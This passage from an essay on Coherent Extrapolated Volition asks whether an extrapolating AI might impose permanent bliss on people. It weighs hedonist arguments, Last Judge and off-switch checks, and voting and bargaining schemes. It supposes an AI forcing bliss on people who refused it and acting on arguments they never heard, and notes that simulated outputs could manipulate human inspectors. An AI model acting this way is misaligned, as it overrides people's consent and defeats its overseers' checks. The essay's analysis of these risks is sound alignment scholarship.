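The weakest part of the argument is the step from noticing that pleasure feels good to concluding that it is good. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), "pleasure feels good" describes an experience, while "pleasure is good" means that there is reason to promote it. He imagines a nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that people can't be wrong about how it feels, but still sees no reason to promote it.

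Carlsmith thinks the argument fails whether or not goodness is a natural property. If goodness is outside the natural world, examining a feeling, which is part of the natural world, can't reveal it. If goodness is a natural property, someone still has to show which property the word "good" refers to, and examining pleasure doesn't show that.

Sinhababu believes that goodness is a natural property, pleasure, much as water is H₂O. His *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* compares his use of introspection to Galileo's use of the telescope, which had proved reliable about distant things on Earth before Galileo turned it on Jupiter. But Galileo used the telescope to find out what was there in both cases. Introspection has proved reliable about what experiences are like, while Sinhababu uses it to find out which of them are worth promoting.

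In the same essay, Sinhababu gives an argument that doesn't rely on introspection. He proposes that something is good if every possible being with moral feelings should take pleasure in it, and that a feeling is as it should be when it represents its object accurately. Different beings take pleasure in very different things, so he looks for an object that pleasure would represent accurately for all of them. The only one he finds is pleasure itself, which the feeling matches as a quotation matches the words it repeats.

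This assumes that a pleasant feeling represents things by resembling them. But ordinarily, a woman's delight that her friend has recovered is about the friend's health, and it isn't inaccurate just because health is not a feeling. Sinhababu cites experiments in which a bad smell or an annoying typeface led people to judge actions more harshly. The results suggest that feelings influence moral beliefs, but the feelings could just as well have led people astray.

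Carlsmith also describes a case very close to imposed bliss. Phoebe is a physicist with a loving family who has signed a notarized refusal to enter an experience machine. Her neighbor Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her, puts her in one, and replaces her with an android that her family will never detect. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain. Another neighbor, Wendell, sees everything and wants to break the machine with an axe, because Phoebe had the right to decide and she had said no. Sinhababu would count Wendell's reaction among the unreliable intuitions. Carlsmith sees no reason to think it is a worse guide to real value than the judgment that the pleasure of a hot bath is good.

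### From believing in hedonism to wanting bliss

Suppose the argument convinced Ines anyway. Sinhababu asks her to doubt that other things matter, which is weaker than denying it, and a doubt leaves some probability that they do. Say the operation would give her 100 units of pleasure, and the best ordinary life the AI could arrange would give her 90, together with love and knowledge that would be worth another 50 if they matter at all. Let *q* be the probability she gives to their mattering. If she goes by expected value, she should refuse the operation when

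90 + 50*q* > 100,

which means when *q* is above one in five. She could think hedonism probably true and still sensibly say no. The same doubt would do much less to protect distant galaxies, where the gap in pleasure could be far larger.

She might also accept hedonism and want what she wanted before. Sinhababu's theory of moral concepts doesn't connect them with motivation, so Ines could believe that only pleasure is good and still want her daughter's company, much as people believe they should give more to charity and don't. CEV extrapolates from people's wishes, and hers wouldn't have changed. However, she may wish she were someone who acted on her moral beliefs. Under the clause about the people we wished we were, the AI would then extrapolate a version of her who did, and that version might ask for the operation.

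### Evolution and the love of one's own children

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought reason supported two conflicting principles: pursue your own good, and give everyone's good equal weight. As Hauskeller explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015), this kept Sidgwick from concluding that utilitarianism was the only rational answer. De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to resolve the conflict in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). Evolution easily explains why people favor themselves and their relatives, since ancestors who did so left more descendants. They argue that it does not explain the belief that a stranger's good matters just as much, which they attribute to our general capacity for reason. They conclude that people should trust the impartial principle and distrust the partial one.

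This could undermine Ines's main reason for refusing. Natural selection would have made her love her daughter more than other children whether or not her daughter mattered more. If learning this led her to set that love aside, she would think of her daughter as one person among billions.

That alone would not make her a hedonist. The impartial principle requires her to promote everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what that good is, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge. To become a hedonist, she must also believe that pleasure is good and pain is bad. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) argues that evolution explains this belief more easily than almost any other. He quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks readers to consider how many descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking.

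So if Ines should distrust her love because evolution produced it, she should also distrust her belief that bliss is good. Kahane notes that the theories hardest to explain by evolution include some austere ones, on which a good life is spent contemplating philosophical truths or in celibate communion with God. A humanity that applied the argument consistently might choose a future built around one of these theories instead of hedonism.

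De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution can explain away every theory of well-being, none has an advantage, and people can return to whatever reasons they had before. Kahane compares such people to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great. When they discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them, they shouldn't go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest.

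The claim that reason independently confirms that pain is bad is a weak defense of hedonism, because a parent can say the same about caring for her own child. Sinhababu offers a better defense. Evolution gave animals reliable introspection because they needed to know what they were experiencing, and he thinks the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of that ability. Kahane considers a similar reply about pain and points out that even if evolution made people accurate about what pain is like, it could also explain their belief that pain is bad without that belief being true. Sinhababu's reply therefore works only if introspection can detect value, which Carlsmith denies.

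Kahane also observes that these debunking arguments lose their force if there are no objective values for beliefs to track. Ines may love her daughter without thinking that her love tracks an objective value, and then learning where it came from gives her nothing to correct. Crisp (2025) is more sympathetic to the argument against partiality and contrasts the stability of utilitarian reasons with the vulnerability of egoistic ones. But Ines's refusal doesn't rest on egoism, since she wants something for her daughter as well as for herself.

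### A mind that understands all experience

David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, made a bolder claim in LessWrong comments that he collected as HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). He thinks a mind can't be truly superintelligent unless it understands experiences from the inside, including those of other creatures, and that nobody can understand agony this way and remain indifferent to it, because agony is inherently disturbing. He sees pleasure and pain as the world's built-in measure of value. On his view, a machine whose only goal was making paperclips might, after discovering bliss, give up all its paperclips to create more bliss.

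Pearce explains other values by imagining a man whom experimenters have conditioned to adore paperclips. If the man studied his brain, he would find that paperclips seem precious only because of signals from his pleasure centers. If he took a drug that blocked those signals, he would feel nothing for paperclips. Pearce thinks he would then realize that the value had never been in the paperclips. A drug could presumably do the same to Ines's feelings about her daughter.

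This shows that Ines needs a working emotional system to care about her daughter, but not that she cares about the working of that system. She also needs eyes to see her daughter, but that doesn't mean she is looking at her own eyes.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky objected that Pearce was mistaking a fact about his own motivation for a property of happiness. Pearce replied that bliss can occur without any motivation, for instance if someone blocks the dopamine system and applies opioids directly to the brain's hedonic hotspots. His reply is consistent with the research on wanting and liking, but it weakens his case. If a mind can be in bliss without wanting anything, it can know bliss from the inside without wanting to produce more of it. Agony may be different, so Pearce's argument is more convincing as a reason to prevent suffering than to maximize pleasure.

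Much of what Pearce wrote on HedWeb also supports a conclusion other than hedonism. He argues that each of us suffers from the illusion of being the center of the universe, and that an ideally rational agent would weigh other creatures' preferences by their strength. In his view, a slave owner who put her own comfort above her slaves' stronger desire for freedom would be mistaken about the world. Allan was wrong to kidnap Phoebe by that standard, since her preference for staying out of the machine was extremely strong. Pearce recognizes a tension between satisfying preferences and maximizing pleasure. He notes that surrounding our region of the universe with matter designed for pleasure seems to be a duty if the goal is to maximize pleasure, but that most people who favor satisfying preferences are indifferent to it.

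Pearce doesn't recommend rushing to this outcome. He hopes to raise everyone's normal level of happiness while leaving most of their existing values intact, including the belief that some things matter more than happiness. He says he might regard classical utilitarian AI researchers as a severe danger to humanity if he expected an AI to become superintelligent very suddenly and didn't want it to convert him into pleasure-producing matter.

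### If one of the arguments succeeded

Yudkowsky expected readers to propose moral theories they considered beyond dispute. He answered that he had no time to pick theirs out of a million others and didn't need to. If a chain of moral reasoning is so evident that any open-minded person must accept it, the extrapolated people would accept it too, and CEV would act on it "on the next round", meaning that they would use the initial dynamic to write a successor that followed the new theory. If that theory were hedonism, the successor would maximize pleasure. Yudkowsky designed the procedure to allow for this, though he didn't expect it and thought it quite unlikely that a single theory unified all of morality.

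The arguments for hedonism so far fall far short of his standard. Carlsmith and Kahane have examined them closely and still reject them. But extrapolated people would have far longer to think, and might find an argument nobody has thought of yet.

People might also accept hedonism and still hate the result. Sinhababu predicts that hedonism will keep feeling wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion persists after people learn that it is one. An extrapolated Ines could accept the argument and still recoil from a universe of ecstatic minds. Yudkowsky's defense of CEV relies on that recoil, but CEV also lets Ines decide which of her feelings the AI should count, and she would tell it to ignore her disgust if she had come to regard that disgust as a bias.

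Whether it would be a failure or a discovery for reflection to end in hedonism depends partly on what one thinks CEV is for. Someone who wants CEV to prevent a world of bliss would call it a failure. Yudkowsky could not call it that, because he wanted a procedure that could correct its designers' moral errors, and designers can't know in advance which of their convictions are errors. In his thought experiment on Arbital, ancient Greeks build a CEV and are horrified that the future it plans has no glorious deaths in battle. Modern readers think the Greeks should let it run. A hedonist would say that modern readers who are horrified by a future of bliss are in the same position as the Greeks.

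Sinhababu similarly says that the moral truth, whatever it is, would feel wrong to most people. This is a reasonable warning against trusting disgust too much, but someone could use it to excuse any outcome, including a universe of agony. It also doesn't help us tell a discovery from a mistake in the calculation, since an AI with a subtle flaw and an AI that had found a great moral truth might both report that humanity, on reflection, wanted only pleasure.

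People might be able to tell the difference if they could examine the argument, but Yudkowsky guessed that a CEV that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would do harm, because people should work out their own philosophy. He wanted one that would "shut up and help". This is sensible for emergency aid, such as curing a disease, but with hedonism it would mean that Ines received permanent bliss because of an argument she had never heard. Yudkowsky thought that among human beings, if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter. Ines would have had no chance to disagree.

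The two possible mistakes are also very unequal. If hedonism is true and the AI waits a century to act on it, people lose a century of extra pleasure, but later generations can still correct the error. Acting at once on hedonism when it is false would leave nobody who could notice the mistake. Yudkowsky disliked building irreversible steps into the initial dynamic, and he guessed that people would want CEV to give civilization emergency help without deciding its future for it. An AI limited in this way would leave hedonism for living people to debate. But this limit rests on his guess, and a decisive argument for hedonism could change what people would want.

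### The Last Judge and other final checks

The Last Judge is the check best suited to this situation because the Judge is an actual person with present-day values. Yudkowsky imagined someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He was not sure the finished theory of safe AI would need such a person. His general rule was to trust no part of the system until it had visibly done better than the programmers could.

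In Yudkowsky's example, extrapolated humanity might decide that infants have no duty to grow into ordinary human beings, and let them develop into something else. The Judge would see weeping parents, read wise philosophical justifications, and have to decide whether this was a reason to stop. Yudkowsky admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get at least one wrong. A world of permanent bliss could be even harder to judge, because nobody in it would be visibly distressed.

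A Judge who rejects whatever seems horrifying could block a future that only seems bad by present standards, just as someone from 1800 with the same power might have prevented the world of 2000. But if nobody checks the output, a flaw in the procedure goes unnoticed. In another version of the Greek story, the builders refuse on principle to look at the output, and their faulty CEV turns the world into paperclips. Yudkowsky calls this a tradeoff between safety and moral hazard, meaning the temptation to override any answer one dislikes.

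Yudkowsky tried to limit the programmers' temptation to steer the outcome by letting them stop the AI but not adjust its conclusions. Before its final activation, they may shut it down, vote to do so, or leave the decision to a Judge. He thought that stopping it would leave humanity no worse off than before. That is true only if nobody else is about to launch a worse AI, and he believed that other projects were on course to do so.

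Programmers can steer the outcome by using an off switch repeatedly. If they reject one version of CEV, they can build another, perhaps one that extrapolates an idealized generic human with an initial push toward altruism, and continue until they like the answer. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He thought they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen tries.

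Suppose reflection does lead to hedonism, and nine out of ten faithful versions of the procedure would end in bliss. If the versions are independent, a Judge who rejects bliss every time has a 1 − 0.9³ chance, or about 27 percent, of getting some other answer within three tries, and an 81 percent chance within sixteen. The programmers would then have chosen the future while appearing to consult humanity. Many tries are dangerous even when the Judge is right to reject the early ones. On Arbital, Yudkowsky warns that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

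Yudkowsky also notes that the simulated future might contain things that hack the mind of anyone inspecting it. He suggests putting the Judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no. The Judge would still have no protection from the simulation. A Judge who felt the bliss might approve it for the same reason that a heroin user approves of heroin, while one who saw only motionless bodies might reject something wonderful.

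Arbital also describes a more elaborate check. The AI first extrapolates everyone on Earth. It then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, and this smaller group votes yes or no on the first result. If they vote no, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of the extrapolation that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. The contributors vote on this version too, and if they vote no again, the AI shuts down.

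Yudkowsky designed this to deal with a selfish majority, and it would do little against a persuasive argument for hedonism. The contributors who vote are extrapolated too, so an argument that convinces everyone else will probably convince them. The second version might not exclude a hedonist like Allan either, since he cares a great deal about Phoebe's welfare as he understands it. Of all these checks, only a Last Judge or a programmer with an off switch would let a present-day opinion affect the outcome.

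### The case for and against an explicit ban

A ban on imposed bliss written into the AI would not depend on one person's nerve, but Yudkowsky refused to write in any rights, partly for practical reasons. Each right adds complexity to the design, may contain an error, and may rule out something that made more sense than the designer realized. He also asked how an AI could know that a right was inalienable except by consulting the people who believed in it. If most of extrapolated humanity didn't share that belief, enforcing the right would give a minority power over everyone else.

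Yudkowsky's main reason was fairness, which he tested with a thought experiment. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future. They would be sure of their own morality, but he would beg them not to write it into the machine. He thought they would give him the same advice, so he had to follow it himself.

These objections are weaker against a single ban than against a list. Yudkowsky expected to get at least three rights wrong out of ten. If each right independently had a 70 percent chance of being correct, all ten would be correct less than 3 percent of the time. A rule against forcing permanent bliss on people who refuse it is probably a safer choice than most. The al-Qaeda test also gives a different result for this rule, because Yudkowsky would hardly object if the terrorists promised never to wirehead him against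 his will, and they would presumably welcome the same promise from him.

A permanent ban on bliss would bind even people who had come to want it, but a rule requiring consent would not. Such a rule could forbid the AI to remove a living person's capacity to want other things unless that person, as they are now and not as the AI extrapolates them, understood the change and agreed to it. Ines could then accept the change if she came to see that hedonism is right, and her refusal would protect her if hedonism is a mistake. Yudkowsky hoped that humanity would eventually become wise enough to replace extrapolation with direct voting, and a consent rule would give Ines a direct vote on this question from the start.

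He would have had doubts about it. He once held that nobody should affect another person even slightly without consent, but gave this up because so much of human life consists of such effects. Infants, for example, can't consent to growing up. A rule limited to permanent bliss avoids most of that difficulty, but somebody would still have to decide for people with advanced dementia and define how much relief from pain counts as bliss. A superintelligence might also be able to talk almost anyone into consenting. The designers would have to forbid it to try, and the AI would have to distinguish informing people from manipulating them.

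A consent rule also wouldn't stop the AI from filling other galaxies with new, ecstatic minds, since those minds would never have refused anything. To prevent this, the designers would need a second rule limiting how the AI may use unowned matter. Yudkowsky's fear of getting rights wrong is much more persuasive for this rule than for the consent rule, because most people know whether they want someone to operate on their brain, but hardly anyone has a considered opinion about what to do with a galaxy.

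## What happens if extrapolated wishes do not converge

An AI following CEV acts only on wishes that people's extrapolated selves share. Premise 3 is that these selves agree strongly enough to rank some achievable future above one containing only pleasure. If they were too divided to rank the two, the AI would have no instruction either to put Ines in bliss or to protect her from it. If those who favored bliss outweighed those who opposed it, the AI would have an instruction to supply it.

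Even one person's extrapolated wishes can conflict, because that person may have several possible extrapolated selves who want different things.

### One person with several answers

Suppose the AI gives its model of Ines ten lessons that bear on the operation, including an accurate idea of how bliss feels, the evolutionary explanation of parental love, the case for hedonism, and her daughter's life as an adult. What she learns early may change how she interprets the rest, even though she ends up with the same information in any order. If she hears the evolutionary explanation first, she may feel some detachment as she watches her daughter grow up, and later find hedonism persuasive. If she watches her daughter grow up first, the same explanation may strike her as a curious fact about where love comes from. Ten lessons can be given in 3,628,800 orders, and the phrase "knew more" doesn't specify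 which one the AI should use.

If 60 percent of the lesson orders end with Ines refusing bliss and 40 percent with her accepting it, a programmer could let the majority decide, but the percentages depend on which orders the programmer counts as sensible ways to learn. Ines could choose the order herself, but she may have no settled view on which is best. Asking her after the lessons doesn't help, because she will probably approve of whichever education she received, whether it led her to want bliss or refuse it.

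Yudkowsky expected something like this. He wrote that different possible futures of Fred, the hunter-gatherer, would probably write different AIs. He also noted that the wish to be a better person can make someone less predictable, because one open question about whom to become may affect millions of later decisions. It can also make someone more predictable. A person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. In his terms, Ines's volition is spread out, and the AI should not treat 60 percent as a definite no.

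An early forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that such cases are a reason to give up on extrapolation. A hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief might have been a vegetarian mathematician in other circumstances, so the post concludes that there is nothing a person "really" wants. One reader replied that if values depend on circumstances, the AI has to work through more cases, but the question still has an answer. That seems right about the hunter-gatherer, who could want to hunt when food is short and do mathematics when it isn't. It is less convincing about Ines, because she faces one operation in one set of circumstances, and her answer varies only with the order of her lessons.

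The programmers' choices could have similar effects. Yudkowsky allowed that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion. He didn't mind, as long as humanity ended up somewhere nice to live. This attitude is sensible for most disagreements, but if one of the endpoints is permanent bliss, people will want to know which one they are getting. Each endpoint also brings its own standard of what is nice.

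Arbital's advice about circular pizza preferences could even turn a split like Ines's into a yes to the operation. Its most careful suggestion is that the AI work out what the person would ask for once they understood the problem. If that request varies wildly with how the AI explains the problem, the AI should fall back on a simpler method, such as measured enjoyment. Ines's answer does vary with the explanation. With measured enjoyment as the fallback, the AI would choose the operation based on her pleasure, even though her values had not decided the question. A principle against bliss would protect her, as the vegetarian's principle does, only if she kept it in every order of explanation.

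### Reasons to expect agreement

A population can be predictable even when its members are not. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can't predict what any one person would decide but is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on a proposition. If a million people each had an independent 60 percent chance of refusing bliss, the share who refused would almost certainly fall within a fifth of a percentage point of 60. But their choices might not be independent, because CEV also models people growing up together. A single persuasive book or fashion could push most of them the same way, and the share who refused would then be nearly as hard to predict as Ines is.

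Yudkowsky thought that extrapolation would remove many disagreements. Some come from different guesses about facts and would end if people knew more. Others come from solving a problem badly, from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were, or from decisions that people would not want the AI to count. He also expected hatred to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, he wrote, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so their wishes add up.

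His argument about hatred is attractive, but it doesn't settle whether goodwill would favor or oppose universal bliss. People's wishes for everyone to be happy add up at least as well as their wishes for everyone to be free. A sincere hedonist like Allan, who kidnapped Phoebe for her own good, also loves everyone.

Yudkowsky was cautious about how far people's extrapolated wishes would agree, and on Arbital he calls it unlikely that every human mind contains the same implicit moral questions. He compares CEV to the experimental method, which two scientists can both accept even if they disagree about the mass of an electron. People could similarly accept CEV as a fair procedure while still expecting their extrapolated selves to disagree about some things.

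### Reasons to doubt it

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, concludes that people with superintelligent advisers probably would not come to share one accurate view of what makes the future good.

People agree today about health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist wants good health because illness hurts, and someone who cares about satisfied preferences wants it because illness gets in the way of plans. With more powerful technology, each can directly produce what they think is good in itself instead of buying things that are useful to both. A life designed for pleasure alone might then become uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the person who cares about preferences may consider worse than an ordinary life.

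People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation against it while the church was under heavy pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If similar pressures account for much of today's agreement, that agreement may not last in a world where nobody needs to trade with their neighbors or fear them.

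Besides, hardly anyone has reflected for long, so any agreement today is weak evidence that people would agree after the much longer reflection that CEV extrapolates. Forethought compares this to two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten meters. They must still be close together, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Yudkowsky would answer that people who correct their errors are not wandering at random, and he is surely right about disagreements that come from errors. But where disagreements come from different starting values, more thought could move people further apart.

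Even two people who both arrived at classical utilitarianism could still disagree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. If there are no objective moral facts, Forethought sees no reason for them to agree, and compares the odds to those of two people picking the same needle from an astronomical haystack. If there are such facts, people may agree about them and still not want to act on them.

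This lack of convergence is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that CEV will find the best possible future. It weakens premise 3 much less, because that premise requires agreement only that something achievable is better than *b*, the outcome in which the AI has maximized pleasure and everything else is gone. A nun, a chess player and a bus driver may want three incompatible worlds but all rank *b* below all three.

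### What happened when people compared their values

There is a little direct evidence about how much people agree once someone helps them say what they care about. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a method called Moral Graph Elicitation on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three contentious questions that someone might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6.

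A chatbot then interviewed each participant about how an AI should respond. If someone offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It turned the answers into a short card describing a value, such as helping a person find someone with more life experience to talk to. Participants then read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

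The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89 percent of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought their own value was placed fairly, even when others had judged a different one wiser. The researchers left out conflicts they could not resolve, about 4 percent of cases.

These results are encouraging for Yudkowsky's claim that people disagree less than they appear to. But the method converts slogans into personal values before anyone compares them, and many conflicts disappear at that stage. The stories may also have partly persuaded participants, since GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that their results may not carry over to countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China. They expect real struggles over power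 to produce cycles, which the method can't resolve. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, well within the first ten meters in Forethought's comparison. None of the questions was about pleasure.

### Agreement about ingredients and about outcomes

CEV's demand for agreement could itself lead an AI to maximize pleasure. Nearly everyone likes pleasure, but the other things people care about differ. A mother may want her daughter's company, a nun may want to pray, and a chess player may want to win tournaments. An AI that counted only the wishes all three shared might find very few, with pleasure first among them, and conclude that pleasure was what humanity coherently wanted.

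To avoid this, the AI has to look for agreement about whole outcomes. Suppose each of the three gives a 5 to a world of nothing but bliss, an 8 to a world where they keep their own way of life with moderate pleasure, and a 2 to a world organized around someone else's way of life. A world organized around one person's way of life would then get an 8 from that person and a 2 from each of the others. But a world where each person keeps their own would get an 8 from all three, so they agree that it is better than bliss even though they disagree about prayer and chess.

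Yudkowsky's definition suggests the second method, because he wants the AI to work out what people would decide, not which of their desires overlap. He also guesses that people would want the AI to "satisfice", or aim for a result that is good enough. Such an AI could give emergency aid to relieve the worst pain of all three and stop there. An AI that instead pursued their one shared wish as far as possible would be maximizing pleasure, even though its designers had rejected hedonism.

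People might accept many different worlds. One reader of *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* imagined designing a paradise for dogs without the dominance struggles that real dogs seem to want, and guessed that the dogs wouldn't complain afterwards. The reader suspected that there was no single utopia for humans either, and that a CEV could be less thorough in searching for one. Another reader warned against confusing what someone would not complain about afterwards with what they would willingly choose. This distinction is central to the problem of bliss, because people in permanent bliss would be very unlikely to complain, even if they would not have chosen it beforehand.

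### How strong wishes can outweigh numerous ones

When people disagree about an outcome, CEV considers how strong and clear their preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. Agreement gets stronger as more people actively share a wish, and as they hold it with more emotion or a more settled philosophy. Active opposition weakens agreement, but less so if the opposition is muddled. Yudkowsky thought that blocking an agreement should be easier than creating one.

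He gave no formula, so the following numbers are only an illustration. A group's weight is the percentage of people in it, multiplied by the strength of their wish (from 0 to 10) and its clarity (from 0 to 1). Opposition counts double to make blocking easier.

| Group | People per 100 | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly want bliss for everyone | 55 | 2 | 0.5 | 55 |
| Strongly oppose bliss for everyone | 25 | 8 | 0.9 | 180 |
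| Want bliss only for themselves | 20 | 6 | 0.8 | 96 |

Suppose the AI considers putting everyone in bliss. The mild majority is in favor. People who want bliss only for themselves would also get it, so we can count them as full supporters, which brings total support to 151. Opposition totals 180, or 360 when doubled, so the plan fails even though 75 out of 100 people would go along with it.

Now suppose the AI considers allowing bliss only for those who ask. If the mild majority supports this as strongly as before, the total in favor is still 151. But the opponents may care much less about what other people do to themselves. If the strength of their objection is *s*, their doubled weight is 25 × *s* × 0.9 × 2, or 45*s*. The plan succeeds whenever *s* is below about 3.4, so the outcome in this example depends almost entirely on how much the opponents mind other people's choices.

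The protection against universal bliss disappears if the majority becomes more committed. If reflection gives the 55 a clarity of 0.9, they and the 20 outweigh the opponents once the strength of the majority's wish passes about 5.3. So mild enthusiasm for bliss is not very dangerous under CEV, but a convincing argument for hedonism, of the kind Sinhababu hopes to supply, could be. Yudkowsky also later made his rules about coherence optional, and without the doubling, the original plan for universal bliss fails by only 180 to 151.

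The result also depends on how the AI measures the strength of a wish. If it measured strength by how much pleasure or distress each outcome would cause, the groups that wanted bliss would get enormous scores, because bliss is designed to cause as much pleasure as possible. The AI would then be using a hedonist standard to decide whether hedonism should win. Yudkowsky's mention of settled philosophy suggests a better measure, since people can hold a conviction firmly without strong emotion, but he didn't explain how to compare a conviction with an emotion.

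### Hedonist majorities and bargaining

A large and committed majority could do more than outvote the rest. Yudkowsky worried that if 80 percent of humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20 percent another, the majority might take away the minority's vote or make sure that the minority grew up to be like them. He was thinking of selfish people, but a majority of selfish hedonists would be fairly safe for Ines, because they want bliss for themselves and need nothing from her. Impartial hedonists are more dangerous because they want her to have bliss too.

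Such a majority might still disagree about which kind of bliss is best, as Forethought's two utilitarians do, but that disagreement would give Ines only limited protection. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a helper who can bring only one kind of juice to two people. The helper should look for a juice they both like. Failing that, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide whose preference wins. Hedonists who agreed that any kind of bliss was better than driving a bus could settle their differences in the same way.

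People with opposing wishes might also bargain. Arbital cites Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each delegate has limited influence and can use most of it on the questions they care about most. Yudkowsky uses this model to reassure vegans that even a small group that strongly objected to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because most people would gain very little from it in a world with a superintelligence.

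The outcome of a bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. In a note that Yudkowsky added in 2023, he credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in Bostrom's original version, where each delegate would have some chance of becoming dictator if there were no deal. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, an ordinary person who refuses to bargain can expect

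0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Since this is worse than nothing, ordinary people would do better to give the 1 percent all the resources in exchange for a promise not to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from that baseline. He added that anyone who might miss the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to build a CEV.

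Cederborg's point also covers people who mean no harm but want something that others would find terrible. An impartial hedonist would be such a person to someone who considered permanent bliss as bad as hell, and a handful of hedonists could extract huge concessions. But most people who dislike the idea of permanent bliss probably see it as an empty future, not a torment. If that future counts as 0, the same calculation gives 0.99, and the hedonists have hardly any more bargaining power than their numbers alone would give them.

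Hedonists may not need much support. Forethought thinks that trade between people with different values is the most likely route to a very good future. In one deal it describes, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, get all the other reachable galaxies. Both sides could consider the result nearly perfect. If the utilitarians were also hedonists, they would fill those galaxies with ecstatic minds, and everyone would have agreed to it. Like the vegans, the hedonists would succeed because they are a minority who care intensely about something that most people barely care about. Only people who strongly objected to what happened in distant galaxies could stop the deal.

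The ecstatic minds would not have a vote, because Arbital limits the extrapolation to people now alive. Yudkowsky chose this limit partly for political reasons, since living people can object if a project leaves them out, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary to agree on. In a comment on the page, one reader doubted that this boundary was any more natural than alternatives such as weighting people by their present influence or counting future generations. A designer who counted future people would have to decide which ones. If they included every ecstatic mind the AI could build, those minds would outvote everyone now living.

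### What the AI does without agreement, and who may choose bliss

Arbital advises that the AI leave things alone where people's wishes don't cohere. It should stop machines from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone wants them stopped, but let people eat whatever pizza they like. Yudkowsky's essay adds that some of humanity's possible futures depend on decisions nobody has made yet, and that the AI should wait and keep those options open.

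Waiting for people to decide is good protection against imposed bliss. Putting everyone into a state in which they want nothing else would end the wait, because nobody would be left to decide anything. An AI unsure what humanity wanted would therefore have a particular reason to avoid permanent bliss, beyond its reasons to avoid other large changes.

It is less clear what keeping options open means for someone who asks for bliss. If the AI lets Ines have the operation, it respects her freedom but removes all her later choices. If it refuses, she keeps her later choices but loses this one. As a compromise, the AI could make the operation reversible, waking her after a month, restoring her ordinary desires and asking again. That isn't the operation she was offered, but it would suit someone who asked only because of a temporary low mood.

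Yudkowsky considered a simpler arrangement in which the AI gives each person their own extrapolated wish. Ines would get the operation if her extrapolated self wanted it, whatever anyone else thought. He rejected this as a starting point because once each person's wish is final, the rules can't be changed without overriding somebody. If humanity started with a collective procedure instead, it could still choose to hand power to individuals later.

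Until then, extrapolated humanity would make the rules about voluntary bliss. It might allow the operation, forbid it, or require a waiting period and a doctor's opinion that the patient is not depressed. A waiting period seems most likely to win wide agreement, since even people who favor bliss can see its point. A ban is also possible. When readers objected that CEV could let a majority overrule individuals, Yudkowsky asked whether they were sure they didn't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority". If 95 percent of people objected to permanent bliss even for adults who asked for it, the other 5 percent would not get it.

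A permissive rule could also bring about something close to *b* without anyone imposing it. Ignoring births and deaths, suppose that each year 1 percent of the people still living ordinary lives choose bliss. After 300 years, only about 5 percent of the population (0.99³⁰⁰) would still be living ordinary lives. Each choice might be free and well informed, but an AI that had agreed only not to interfere would have no reason to warn people where the choices were leading unless they had also agreed that they wanted a warning.

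If people's wishes did not cohere on anything, CEV would fail. Yudkowsky accepted "nothing" as a possible answer to what humanity wants. He would let designers try a few other reasonable definitions of wanting before giving up, but he would not let the AI invent an agreement. On Arbital he says that a complete failure would probably mean the designers had defined volition in a silly way, since nearly everyone wants not to be eaten by a paperclip machine. If the AI then shut itself down, it would not force bliss on Ines, but she would have no protection from a rival project's machine.

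### Proposals that do without one extrapolated answer

Several recent papers on AI alignment avoid relying on convergence. They disagree about what is wrong with it.

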